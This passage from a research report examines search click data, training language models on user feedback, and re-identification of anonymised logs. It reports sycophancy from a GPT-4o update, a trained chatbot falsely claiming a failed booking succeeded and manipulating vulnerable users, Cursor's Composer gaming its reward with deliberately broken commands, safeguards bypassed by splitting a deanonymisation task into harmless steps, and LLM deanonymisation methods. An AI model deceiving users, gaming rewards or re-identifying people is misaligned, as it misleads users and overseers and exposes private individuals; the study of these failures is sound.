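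The US court's finding that RankEmbed did better than older models with a hundredth of their data supports this. Bing has about a sixteenth of Google's click data, which is enough by volume to train a similar model, but an engine the size of Cliqz might not have enough. The comparison was between two methods, however, and RankEmbed might still improve with more data. Volume is also a poor measure if the missing data are records of rare queries.

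The published estimates mostly predate these methods. Klein and colleagues ran their experiment in 2020, and the Bing logs end in January 2023, a month before Microsoft added a version of ChatGPT to Bing. The findings about rare queries may therefore overstate how much the same records would improve a search engine today. They could also understate it, if language models let a small company use the records without years of engineering. None of these studies varied the amount of click data behind a ranking system built on a language model, so it is unclear which is the case.

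### Better results and more users

Klein and colleagues note that the three engines rank in the same order by quality as by market share in Germany. They add that Google's share hardly changed after Microsoft spent $10 billion on OpenAI and improved Bing with ChatGPT, and suggest that this shows how much data matter compared with algorithms. It could equally show that users do not notice better results or do not respond to them.

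Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,354 American desktop users, most of whom searched with Google, and recorded their searches with a browser extension. When the researchers asked people to choose a search engine, only 1.2 percent of Google users switched to Bing. When they offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58 percent accepted, and a third of those kept using it without further payment. Two thirds of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected.

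Habit also had a strong effect. Another group received $10 to make Bing their default for only two days and got no reminder to change back. Two months later, 46 percent of the Google users who had accepted the money were still using Bing. In a survey, 38 percent of those who kept Bing said they preferred it, while 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or had not bothered. This helps explain why Google spends $26 billion a year on default positions.

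The researchers also made Bing worse for some of the people they had paid to try it by reversing the order of its results. Clicks on the top result fell by 15 percentage points and users rated Bing lower. Bing's market share in this group fell by 3.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the data also fit a fall of up to nine points. If the response is proportional, the 1.3 points that Google's data would add to Bing's click-through rate would move its share by less than one point, even among people who have just tried it. The 2024 liability ruling describes similar evidence from Google's internal experiments that the company could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue.

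Allcott and colleagues then used these results to build a model of the American desktop market. In the model, Bing would gain almost no users from having Google's data, and Google's share would stay at 88.9 percent. Consumers would benefit by about one cent per person per year. The effect remains small even if users respond to quality as strongly as the experiment allows.

Other policies have much larger effects in the model:

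| Policy | Google's share of US desktop search | Change in benefit per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | – |
| Sharing Google's data with Bing | 88.9% | +$0.01 |
| Choice screen in Chrome | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing as the default, then a choice screen after two weeks | 74.2% | +$0.06 |
| Bing as the default | 50.0% | −$72.91 |

A permanent Bing default would reduce Google's share most, but it would leave many people with an engine they like less. The delayed choice screen works better because people try Bing before they decide. In the model, adding data sharing to such a policy has little effect. If users knew how good both engines were and could switch without effort, Google's share would be 75.7 percent without sharing and 75.6 percent with it.

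The researchers call their calculations about data speculative. Their participants used desktop computers, were better educated and richer than the average American, and took online surveys for money. The model leaves out word of mouth, which could spread the news that Bing had improved, and any response by Google, which might try to protect its advantage.

Bing is also an unusual recipient, because it was already good enough that a third of the people who tried it kept using it. In Klein and colleagues' test, Bing scored within 0.25 points of Google on the rarest queries and never returned an empty page. Cliqz was a point behind and found nothing for 3 percent of queries. Users may tolerate a slightly worse ranking but abandon an engine that regularly finds nothing, and reversing the order of Bing's results did not test this. Sharing data could therefore make a small engine usable even if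 it does nothing for Bing's market share, though the small engine would still have to persuade people to try it.

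## Experiments on what user interactions add to AI models

Search logs help a chatbot find pages, but developers can use records of conversations to train the language model itself, teaching it which answers people like, what they tend to ask and when they would rather not be interrupted. If models could learn these things only from such records, the companies with the most users would have a lead in chatbots like Google's in search. Experiments since 2024 suggest that user records improve models, but mostly by small amounts, and that developers can get much of the same benefit in other ways.

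### From a conversation to a training signal

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot how to play the grand prix attack, and it replies with advice on overtaking in Formula 1. The user could give explicit feedback by pressing a thumbs-down button, or implicit feedback by typing "I meant the chess opening". Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort implicit feedback like this into four types: users rephrase the question, point out a mistake, correct it, or ask for something the answer left out.

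Other products record actions instead of words. Some code editors suggest the next lines of code, and the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open reimplementation of such a system, in which the editor logs a rejection when the programmer does not press Tab within ten seconds, even if they have only stopped to answer the phone.

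Many training methods need preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same question and a judgement about which is better. Users rarely compare two answers in everyday use (*CleanRM*, 2026), so developers construct the pairs. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a study from Meta, Jin, Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite each disappointing answer to address the user's complaint. In the example, the rewrite about chess would become the preferred answer and the reply about Formula 1 the rejected one.

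Developers then use the pairs to train the model, often through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, and a second model, called a reward model, scores them by predicting people's judgements. An algorithm adjusts the first model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. Another method, direct preference optimisation, skips the scoring and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

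Some methods don't need pairs of answers. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) graded each answer on its own, from 1 (the user rejected it) to 4 (the user was clearly satisfied). Their reward model estimates the chances that an answer deserves a grade above 1, above 2 and above 3, and adds these chances to 1. If the chances are 90, 60 and 10 percent, the score is 2.6.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use no grades either. They compute the probability of each word in the model's answer, first without the user's next message and then with it. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. Given the complaint, the extra words become less probable, and training makes the model less likely to write them. A word whose probability falls from 80 to 10 percent would score log(0.1/0.8),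 or about −2.1. If the next message is about something else, the scores stay close to zero and the model barely changes.

### Why the signal is noisy

Most of this research uses WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations. Its creators offered free access to OpenAI's models to people who agreed to share their logs. Peng and colleagues sampled 10,000 follow-up messages from it and found that 82 percent contained no explicit feedback, 17 percent contained negative feedback and 1 percent contained positive feedback. Jin and colleagues used a broader definition that includes refining the original request, and their figures imply that about 36 percent of follow-ups in WildChat contain feedback.

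Labelling the messages introduces errors too. When Liu and colleagues had a small OpenAI model look for feedback in whole conversations, it found only 36 percent of the cases that human readers marked. Praise can also be misleading. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praise a chatbot for helping with something it should have refused.

More data does not necessarily correct for errors in user ratings. According to *CleanRM*, a reward model learns to misjudge any kind of answer that users mostly mislabel, and developers cannot tell from the noisy labels alone which kinds those are. The paper proposes using a small set of carefully checked labels, so a developer with a billion ratings may still need paid annotators.

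### What real conversations add

Jin and colleagues compared training Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with and without information from users. They tested two methods. One rewrote poor answers, and the other used a reward model to choose among many candidate answers. In the table, personalisation is the percentage of cases in which an AI judge rated an answer as better suited to the user than ChatGPT's original one. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a general test of how well models follow instructions.

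| Training | Personalisation | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites without user feedback | 52.5% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites with user feedback | 54.6% | 35.2% |
| Reward model that ignores who the user is | 52.7% | 77.0% |
| Reward model that sees a profile of the user | 61.0% | 77.9% |

Training improved the model a lot, but user feedback and profiles added less than a point on the general test. They added two to eight points on personalisation. The comparison does not measure the value of the users' questions, because every version of the training used them.

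The gains also depended on filtering. Rewrites based on user feedback improved the model by only 2.5 and 3.3 points in two sets of tests without filtering, compared with 23.4 and 17.7 points with it. The filter relied on a reward model, so the feedback was useful mainly to a developer that already had another way to recognise a good answer.

Kleine Buening and colleagues found modest gains with their method. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 14,000 conversations that other researchers had selected from WildChat because they contained feedback. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and its score on a test of knowledge rose from 62.5 to 63.3. With 14,000 randomly chosen conversations, its AlpacaEval score rose only to 50.7, and its score in mathematics and coding fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

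The records came from conversations with OpenAI's models but improved a competitor's model, which suggests that conversation logs would have some value to a rival. Peng and colleagues found the same when they trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward model that had learned from 186,000 graded answers in WildChat. Llama's average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when they used a conventional reward model that had learned from preference pairs.

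Liu and colleagues were more sceptical. They trained two weaker models on new answers that GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, had written to users' questions. The weaker models improved considerably, but mainly because GPT-4o-mini wrote better answers. On WildBench, which tests long and difficult requests, the score of one of them, Mistral-7B, rose from −19 to 56 after training on answers to randomly chosen WildChat questions. It reached 52 when the questions were ones that had led to complaints, and only 32 when GPT-4o-mini had also read the complaints. Feedback did help in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 shorter questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess what users left unsaid may make a model worse at following detailed instructions.

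Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the problem is how researchers evaluate the answers. They inserted errors into good answers, for example by deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every user's account. A small model asked to improve the answers fixed 43 percent of these errors without feedback and 78 percent with it, while a large model fixed 86 percent without feedback and 96 percent with it. With complaints from real conversations, the small model's success rate rose from 26 to 53 percent and the large model's from 70 to 89 percent. When only the large model's version with feedback had solved the real user's problem, an AI judge still preferred that version in only 34 percent of cases.

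This is good evidence that complaints contain information that models and AI judges miss. The figures for real conversations are less reliable than those for inserted errors, because a new answer counted as a success if it addressed the complaint, which favours a model that has read the complaint. Human checkers also agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts on these conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a model could repair an answer, and did not train a model to avoid the mistake next time. About half of the complaints they extracted applied only to the person who made them, like a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe.

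Large models have less to gain from the help, since they solved 70 percent of real users' problems without it. The training experiments used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than leading chatbots, so their gains may overstate what the same records would add to a leading developer's model. But 14,000 conversations are a tiny fraction of what ChatGPT handles in a day, and no published experiment has measured the effect of training on billions of conversations.

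The variety of users seems to matter as well as the volume of data. Jin and colleagues got better results with data from 1,268 users than with the same amount of data from 10 users, and Peng and colleagues found a similar benefit from having ten times as many users. But a company can find a thousand varied users without dominating a market.

### Privileged access to Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people question two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes determine a widely followed ranking of models, and the questions and votes are also useful training data. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of this data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent. Companies that ran their own models could record every question those models received,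 while developers whose models ran on other companies' servers often had to rely on public data or request a 20 percent sample.

To measure the value of this access, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of Arena data. They then compared the copies with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena questions, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena questions | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
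|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the model's win rate but did not improve its general knowledge. Singh and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the model got better at the test but not better overall. Questions on the site often recur, and in their sample 7.3 percent of those from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

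The Arena's users also have unusual interests. A published sample of 33,000 conversations contains dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mention Chaucer. But for a company whose customers resemble these users, fitting their questions better would be a real improvement. The experiment did not separate the value of the questions from the value of the answers and votes. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but their result agrees with the finding that conversation data helps most with the kinds of requests it contains.

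### Accepted and rejected code

The company Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published the clearest account of a commercial product that learns from its users' reactions. Its Tab model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is

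0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model gets a higher reward by making no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25 percent. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 percent (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the user data mostly taught the model when not to make a suggestion.

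The method works only with reactions to the current model's own suggestions, because a changed model makes different ones. Cursor therefore releases a new version to users and collects their reactions within two hours. A rival could not use Cursor's old logs in the same process, but it could use them to train a model that predicts which suggestions programmers accept.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that in tests with real users, the number of Composer's edits that programmers kept rose by 2.28 percent, and complaints in follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. These gains are small, and they added to abilities the model already had from other training. Cursor built the next version, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, an openly available Chinese model, as Kimi's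 developer confirmed in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces. Cursor could thus start with the general abilities of another company's model and add what it had learned from its own users.

### When approval rewards the wrong behaviour

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

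The ratings were probably not the only cause, since OpenAI also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations. But the company acknowledged that users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Tests with a small number of users before the release had not revealed the problem, because those users liked the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company overruled them. OpenAI said in its first statement on the case, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

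Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small Llama model, which already had safety training, to win approval from simulated users. In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see it for themselves, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of travelling. In another, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted support for it.

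The model learned to target vulnerable users even when they made up only 2 percent of the total, and it behaved normally with everyone else. Adding safety training during the process did little to prevent this, and filtering out harmful conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect this behaviour.

The experiment shows that a small group of users can teach a model harmful behaviour that an average rating would hide. It does not establish how often this would happen with real users, because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers and described the vulnerable ones in ways that implied they were gullible.

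Cursor found milder cases of reward gaming in a real product. Composer learned to deliberately issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor's system discarded those attempts instead of counting them as failures. It also learned to ask questions to avoid making risky edits. Cursor changed the reward in response to both problems.

Peng and colleagues found that a few misleading ratings can have a large effect. Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, and the researchers corrected 572 such complaints among their 186,000 records. With these corrections, a reward model chose the proper refusal over a harmful answer in 90.4 percent of test cases, compared with 28.5 percent without them. The corrections also made the model more likely to prefer refusing harmless requests. A company that received a rival's conversation logs would need to find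 such errors itself, or its own model could become less safe.

### Substitutes for real logs

The established alternative to user ratings is to pay people to compare answers. Peng and colleagues built a reward model without such comparisons. It did better than conventional models on tests of whether a model can ignore style and length and choose the correct answer, but worse on RewardBench, a general test, where it scored 86 percent against 95 percent for the best conventional model. Real logs and paid comparisons are therefore largely interchangeable, and the main advantage of logs is that they are cheaper.

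Developers can also simulate users. Jin and colleagues did this for mathematics because they had no public conversations in which people corrected a chatbot's reasoning. Their simulated users relied on existing human annotations to point to the step that contained an error, without explaining the error. Training on these exchanges raised the average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8 percent. *UserRL* (2025) provides eight simulated environments for practising conversations, and models trained in them also did better with real users in some tests.

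Simulation is less convincing for personal taste. After only 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, Kleine Buening and colleagues' model beat its original version more than 85 percent of the time. But the same language model played the user and judged the results, and real people have less consistent preferences. Cursor's engineers say they train on real reactions because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

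Developers can get round the problem in coding, because a program can often check the answer. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2, according to Pulse 2.0's *Cursor*. In one type of task, the developers remove a feature from a working program and have the model rebuild it, and automatic tests check whether it succeeded. These tasks need no users, though the model still found ways to cheat.

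*ZeroSearch* (2025) trains a search agent, a model that looks things up in several steps, by using a second language model in place of a search engine. The agent writes a query, the second model generates documents that a search might return, and the agent gets a reward for its final answer. The agent can thus learn when to search and how to use the results without any search logs. However, it still needs a real search engine to look up current facts for users, and generated documents cannot make that engine better at finding rare pages.

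### Which abilities depend on scarce data

General knowledge, mathematics and coding appear to depend least on records of user behaviour. Arena data did not improve general knowledge, and training on conversations changed mathematics and coding scores by at most a few points, sometimes lowering them. Developers can improve these abilities with published text, stronger models' answers and tasks whose answers a computer can check. A ban on using shared search data to train general-purpose models would therefore probably do the recipients little harm.

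Models get better at following instructions and writing answers that people like when trained on user data, but training on comparisons by paid raters helps nearly as much. A small developer can also collect its own conversations by offering free access to a chatbot, as the WildChat project did.

Adapting to one person requires that person's own history, which few developers have. A developer could get it through user-directed sharing, but not from anonymised records shared in bulk. Knowing when people want help from a particular product also seems to require real users of that product, so a rival's logs would be only a rough guide.

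Finding the right page for a rare question still depends most on scarce data, because no substitute tested so far provides the clicks of millions of people.

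## Re-identification studies and the limits of anonymisation

The records that help a search engine answer a rare question are also the ones most likely to reveal who asked it. A company that has to share its logs can remove names and account numbers first, but researchers have repeatedly identified people from what remained. Their success rates have ranged from under 4 percent to almost 100 percent, depending mostly on how much each record contains and how the researchers chose the people they tried to identify.

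### Codes, minimum counts and noise

The simplest protection is to pseudonymise data by replacing each person's name with a code. A person's records all stay together under their code, so anyone who links one record to a name learns the rest.

Under k-anonymity, the publisher decides which attributes an outsider might know, such as postcode, sex and date of birth. It then makes them vaguer, or deletes records, until every combination occurs in at least k records. An attack that matched hospital records to a list of voters inspired the rule. The rule does not help if all k people have the same illness, because an outsider who knows that somebody is in the group learns the illness. In a search log the query itself can identify somebody, so the natural version of the rule is to release a query only if at least k people typed it.

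Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produces the release, and it holds whatever outsiders know. Take two logs, D₁ and D₂, that differ only in one person's searches, and a procedure A that turns a log into a release with some randomness. A is differentially private if, for every set S of possible releases,

Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

where Pr means probability. The parameter ε limits how much one person's data can change the chance of any outcome. If e^ε is 1.1, the data can make an outcome at most 10 percent likelier, and if e^ε is 10, at most ten times likelier. The parameter δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

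Suppose that in one week three people search for a rare illness together with the name of a small town. A publisher that applies a minimum count of 30 deletes the query and its clicks. But an attacker who suspects a neighbour of typing this phrase could type it from 29 accounts and wait for the release. If the query appears, somebody else typed it too.

*Releasing Search Queries and Clicks Privately* (Korolova, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2009) describes a method that uses random noise to limit what published search queries reveal about any one person. It keeps only the first few queries from each person, adds a random number to the count of each query, and publishes the query if the total exceeds a threshold. With e^ε at 10, δ at one in 100,000 and one query per person, the threshold is 5.7 and the random number is typically smaller than one. A query that one person typed then has a one in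 100,000 chance of publication, a query that two people typed has a one in 10,000 chance, and a query that three people typed has a one in 1,000 chance. Each extra person makes publication at most ten times likelier, which is the limit set by e^ε.

Keeping one query per person throws away most of the log. If the publisher keeps 20 per person, the noise has to hide somebody who typed the same query 20 times, and the threshold rises to 140. The table gives the chance that a query is published under each rule, calculated from the researchers' formulas and assuming each person who typed it did so once.

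| People who typed the query | Minimum count of 30 | Noise, one query kept per person | Noise, 20 queries kept per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0.1% | about 0% |
| 6 | 0% | 75% | about 0% |
| 30 | 100% | about 100% | about 0% |
| 140 | 100% | about 100% | 50% |
| 170 | 100% | about 100% | 98% |

These figures cover only the decision to publish a query. Releasing its count and clicks requires additional noise and further weakens the privacy guarantee.

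### Search histories, film ratings and browsing

In 2006 the internet company AOL published search logs in which random numbers replaced usernames. Within days, a New York Times reporter identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. According to the newspaper's account, quoted by the security expert Schneier in *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (2006), she had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, several people named Arnold, and homes sold in a particular subdivision. She confirmed that the searches were hers, including many about her friends' illnesses. AOL's chief technology officer resigned and the company fired two employees.

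No single query pointed to her, but a number tied her searches together, which let the reporter identify her. Deleting the number would have made this much harder, but Korolova and colleagues describe ways round that. An attacker can use the times of queries to piece a session back together. Replacing each word with a code also fails, because an attacker with another search log can match the codes to words by how often they occur. Some queries are revealing by themselves, since people type in their own names, addresses and even credit card numbers.

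Netflix, then a film rental service, released the ratings of 500,000 subscribers without names for a contest to predict customers' tastes. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) found that someone who knew a few of a subscriber's ratings and their approximate dates could usually find that subscriber's record. The method scores every record by how well it fits the known facts and accepts the best match if it fits clearly better than the rest. It still works when the dates are two weeks out and some of the ratings are wrong. The researchers compared the records with the public ratings of about 50 Internet Movie Database users and identified two of them, whose Netflix ratings suggested their political views.

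The method works because few people share the same unusual tastes. For the vast majority of subscribers, no other record among the 500,000 was even similar. k-anonymity fails on such data because most of the entries concern unpopular films, each with few ratings. Netflix would have had to delete most of the dataset to make the records look alike, and the same problem applies to search data.

The attacker did need outside data, however, so the method could not identify somebody who had never reviewed films in public or mentioned them to the attacker. The release also covered less than an eighth of Netflix's subscribers, so the method had to detect when the person was not in it.

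*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) cites two older studies which found that very few facts can make a person unique. Postcode, birth date and sex single out 87 percent of Americans, and four places and times single out 95 percent of the people in a mobile phone dataset. These figures give the share of people an attacker could identify if the attacker already knew those facts about them and had them right.

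*Replication* (Bird, Segall and Lopatka, 2020) measured the gap between having a unique browsing history and being identifiable from it. The researchers, from Firefox maker Mozilla, collected two separate weeks of browsing data from about 52,000 volunteers and reduced each history to a list of the websites visited. Ninety-nine percent of the distinct lists belonged to only one person. When the lists included only the 100 most popular sites, the figure was still between 92 and 95 percent.

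The researchers then tried to match each person's list from the first week to their list from the second by picking the one with the most overlap. Among people who had visited more than 50 sites, this worked for fewer than 10 percent when the lists covered 100 sites, and for about half when they covered 10,000. When websites were replaced with categories, such as news or sport, 97 percent of the lists were unique but only 8 percent of these people could be matched. People's habits change from week to week, so even a unique list may look more like a stranger's list from the next week than the same person's.

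The re-identification rate reached about 80 percent for people who had visited more than 150 sites. That group contained only 1,766 people, and the researchers found that the rate falls by roughly ten percentage points each time the number of candidates grows tenfold. A better matching method would probably raise the rate. A correct match only linked two browsing histories, however, so an attacker would still need a name for one of them to identify the person.

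### Language models as investigators

These attacks took specialists or reporters time. Language models can now automate much of the work, and they can use ordinary text, which the Netflix method could not.

Lermen and colleagues gave descriptions of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News to a language model that could search the web. The users had all linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who they were. The researchers removed the names and links before the test. The model identified 226 users, or 67 percent, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

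The researchers also built a cheaper method for identifying large numbers of people. One model summarises what each person has revealed, a search program finds the 100 most similar profiles, and stronger models choose among them and estimate how likely the match is. With the confidence threshold set so that 99 percent of accepted matches were correct, this method matched 45 percent of 987 LinkedIn profiles to the correct account among 89,000, compared with 0.1 percent for a version of the Netflix method.

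A larger pool of candidates gave limited protection. If the attacker accepted one wrong guess in ten, the success rate fell from 68 percent among 1,000 candidates to 55 percent among 89,000. Having fewer details on record protected people better. When the researchers tried to match Reddit users by their comments about films in different forums, they identified 48 percent of those who had mentioned at least ten of the same films in both places, but only 3 percent of those with one film in common.

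Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their Hacker News users were easier to identify than most, since people who link to their LinkedIn pages are not trying to hide. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to other people better than the rate of correct ones. An attacker might therefore identify fewer people in practice but still know which guesses to trust.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues returned to the two older cases in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026). They recreated the Netflix attack on groups of 1,000 subscribers. The attacker had imprecise ratings and dates for two to eight of a subscriber's films. With eight films, both the original method and OpenAI's GPT-5 identified about 99 percent of the subscribers. With two, GPT-5 identified 79 percent, the original method 56 to 60 percent, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 53 percent. In these tests, the main advantage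 of using a model was that nobody had to design an attack method.

From the AOL logs, the researchers selected 40 long search histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests, after removing histories in which users had searched for their own names. For ten of them, a Google model with web access named a person whose identity the researchers could confirm from public evidence. This shows that old search histories can identify people without containing their names. It does not measure the risk to the average AOL user, because the researchers chose histories with many clues.

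Subject matter can help identify the author of even a short text. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), language models picked the author of an anonymised scientific text from a group of close colleagues 42 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for human researchers.

### Released interviews and conversations

Chatbot conversations might seem a greater privacy risk than search logs, because people explain themselves at length and answer follow-up questions. Several researchers have tested this on 1,250 interviews about work. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, conducted the interviews with an AI interviewer and published them in December 2025 after removing names.

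Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used widely available models to link six interviews with scientists to particular publications. The models' safeguards did not prevent this, because Li could split the task into harmless-looking steps. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, later searched the whole collection. Ko and colleagues examined 1,916 ordinary ChatGPT sessions. The table lists these results alongside how the researchers chose their material.

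| Study | Material | People or interviews matched |
|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 interviews with scientists who described specific projects | 6 |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 interviews with scientists who discussed past research | 9 |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 interviews | 43 |
| Ko and colleagues | 30 ChatGPT conversations with personal content, out of 1,916 | 1 |

The success rate is 3.4 percent for the whole collection and about a quarter for scientists who described their projects, whose publications are easy to find. Wen and Li used a small model when they tried to identify interviewees directly, so a stronger one might identify more. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the matches against a list of names. Lermen and colleagues rejected two of their model's 11 answers because the interviews contradicted them. Ko and colleagues could confirm the identity of their one ChatGPT user, who belonged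 to their own research group of at most 12 people.

To measure success against known answers, Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews using public details about people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five best configurations of the models identified the person in 47 to 48 percent of the interviews. Most failures happened at the search stage. Once a page about the right person appeared in the results, the models named that person 91 percent of the time, but even the best configuration found such a page for only 53 percent of the interviews. People with less public information are therefore harder to identify, but the study provides little evidence about them because all its subjects had a public profile.

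With web search turned off, three openly available models still identified 15 to 28 percent of the people from what they had learned in training. Masking the names, places and organisations that standard software recognises also gave weak protection, cutting average accuracy from 75 to 62 percent in a sample of 143 interviews where at least one model had identified the interviewee. Replacing personal details with false ones cut accuracy to 34 percent, but this makes the text less truthful, and some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

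An attacker may also want to link conversations to an account instead of finding a name on the web. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested this with WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and SWE-Chat, a smaller collection of programmers' conversations with coding assistants. They assumed that a chatbot company had a person's earlier conversations and wanted to recognise later ones that arrived without a name. A program converted every conversation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and matched each new one to the most similar old one.

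When the researchers allowed the program to wrongly match 10 percent of strangers, it correctly linked at least one conversation for 50 to 75 percent of the programmers, but for at most 10 percent of WildChat's users. There were only about 30 programmers, and they tended to have several times more conversations each than WildChat users.

The WildChat result is well above chance, but an attacker could do little with it. The attack matched known users correctly at about the same rate as it matched strangers wrongly, so if the data contained as many strangers as known users, roughly half of the matched people would be strangers. The attack worked less well when the company's records were older. Software that rewrote the conversations to hide personal details and style barely reduced the success rate, partly because one recognisable conversation was enough to expose a user.

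### What an attacker needs

In the successful attacks, the attacker had many records that belonged to the same person, had outside data about that person, and could tell a good match from a bad one. Breaking search histories into separate queries, as the European rules require, removes much of the first advantage. A query has only a few words, so Pham and colleagues' methods would probably do much worse on single searches than on conversations.

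The need for outside data is a weaker obstacle to re-identification when the recipient is a competitor. A rival search engine or chatbot company has its own records of what its users ask, often linked to their accounts, and some of those people also use Google. It could look for the same unusual query at about the same time in both datasets. Whether this works depends on how precisely the shared data records time and place, and on how many people typed the query. The threat also differs from that posed by a reporter, because a competitor can sign a contract and face penalties for breaking it.

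A recipient could identify people without intending to. Ko and colleagues gave language models two tables of ten records each, one of them anonymous, with one person in both, and asked for an ordinary business analysis. Claude 4.5 reported who the shared person was in 14 to 16 of 20 cases, depending on the type of data, and GPT-5 did so in zero to five. When told to protect privacy, Claude 4.5 did so in 7 percent of cases and GPT-5 in none. The experiment shows that automated analysis can re-identify people unprompted, but the tables were tiny and designed to overlap, so it doesn't estimate how often this would happen with search logs.

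### How little of the long tail survives

Korolova and colleagues tested their noise method on a major search engine's logs from one week in October 2007. With one query per person, they could publish about 0.75 percent of the distinct queries, which made up about 10 percent of all searches. With 20 queries per person, the share of searches rose to about 34 percent, but the share of distinct queries fell to about 0.1 percent.

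The published queries were still useful for some purposes. In a year of logs, the nine most common searches beginning with "fear of" were the same before and after the noise was added, though in a different order. The method also kept some fairly specific queries, such as "how to tie a windsor knot". Making the guarantee stricter by reducing e^ε from 10 to 2 lowered the share of searches covered by the published queries only from 33 to 28 percent, because popular queries pass almost any threshold.

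However, the method removes the records a rival search engine most needs, because a small engine such as Cliqz falls behind Google mainly on rare queries. It also omits the connection between a user's successive queries, unless the user reached the second by clicking a suggestion. The data would therefore usually omit the step from "grand prix" to "grand prix attack", which revealed what Desfontaines wanted.

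Longer logs and larger engines help somewhat. If three new people type a query each week, it reaches a minimum count of 30 after ten weeks. Korolova and colleagues could publish 184 times as many different queries from a year of logs as from a day, but the share of different queries they could publish hardly changed, because a longer log contains more new rare queries. Waiting for a longer log does not help with queries about recent events.

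A publisher can keep more rare queries in a dataset by using a low minimum count and adding no noise. But it then has no mathematical guarantee of privacy and has to manage the remaining risk with contracts, audits and tests, such as those that Google and the European Commission ran on the European dataset. The choice of minimum matters more for rivals than for Google, because each increase removes queries that a small search engine sees too rarely to learn from on its own.

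Some rare queries are more sensitive than others. Three people who search for an obscure chess opening lose almost nothing if a rival learns of it, but three people in a small town who search for a rare illness could lose a great deal. A rule that deletes queries made by too few people would remove both. Keeping only the chess query requires judging what each query reveals, and Wen and Li's results suggest that software that looks for names and places would miss many of the details that identify people.

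## The European order on Google Search data: terms and uptake

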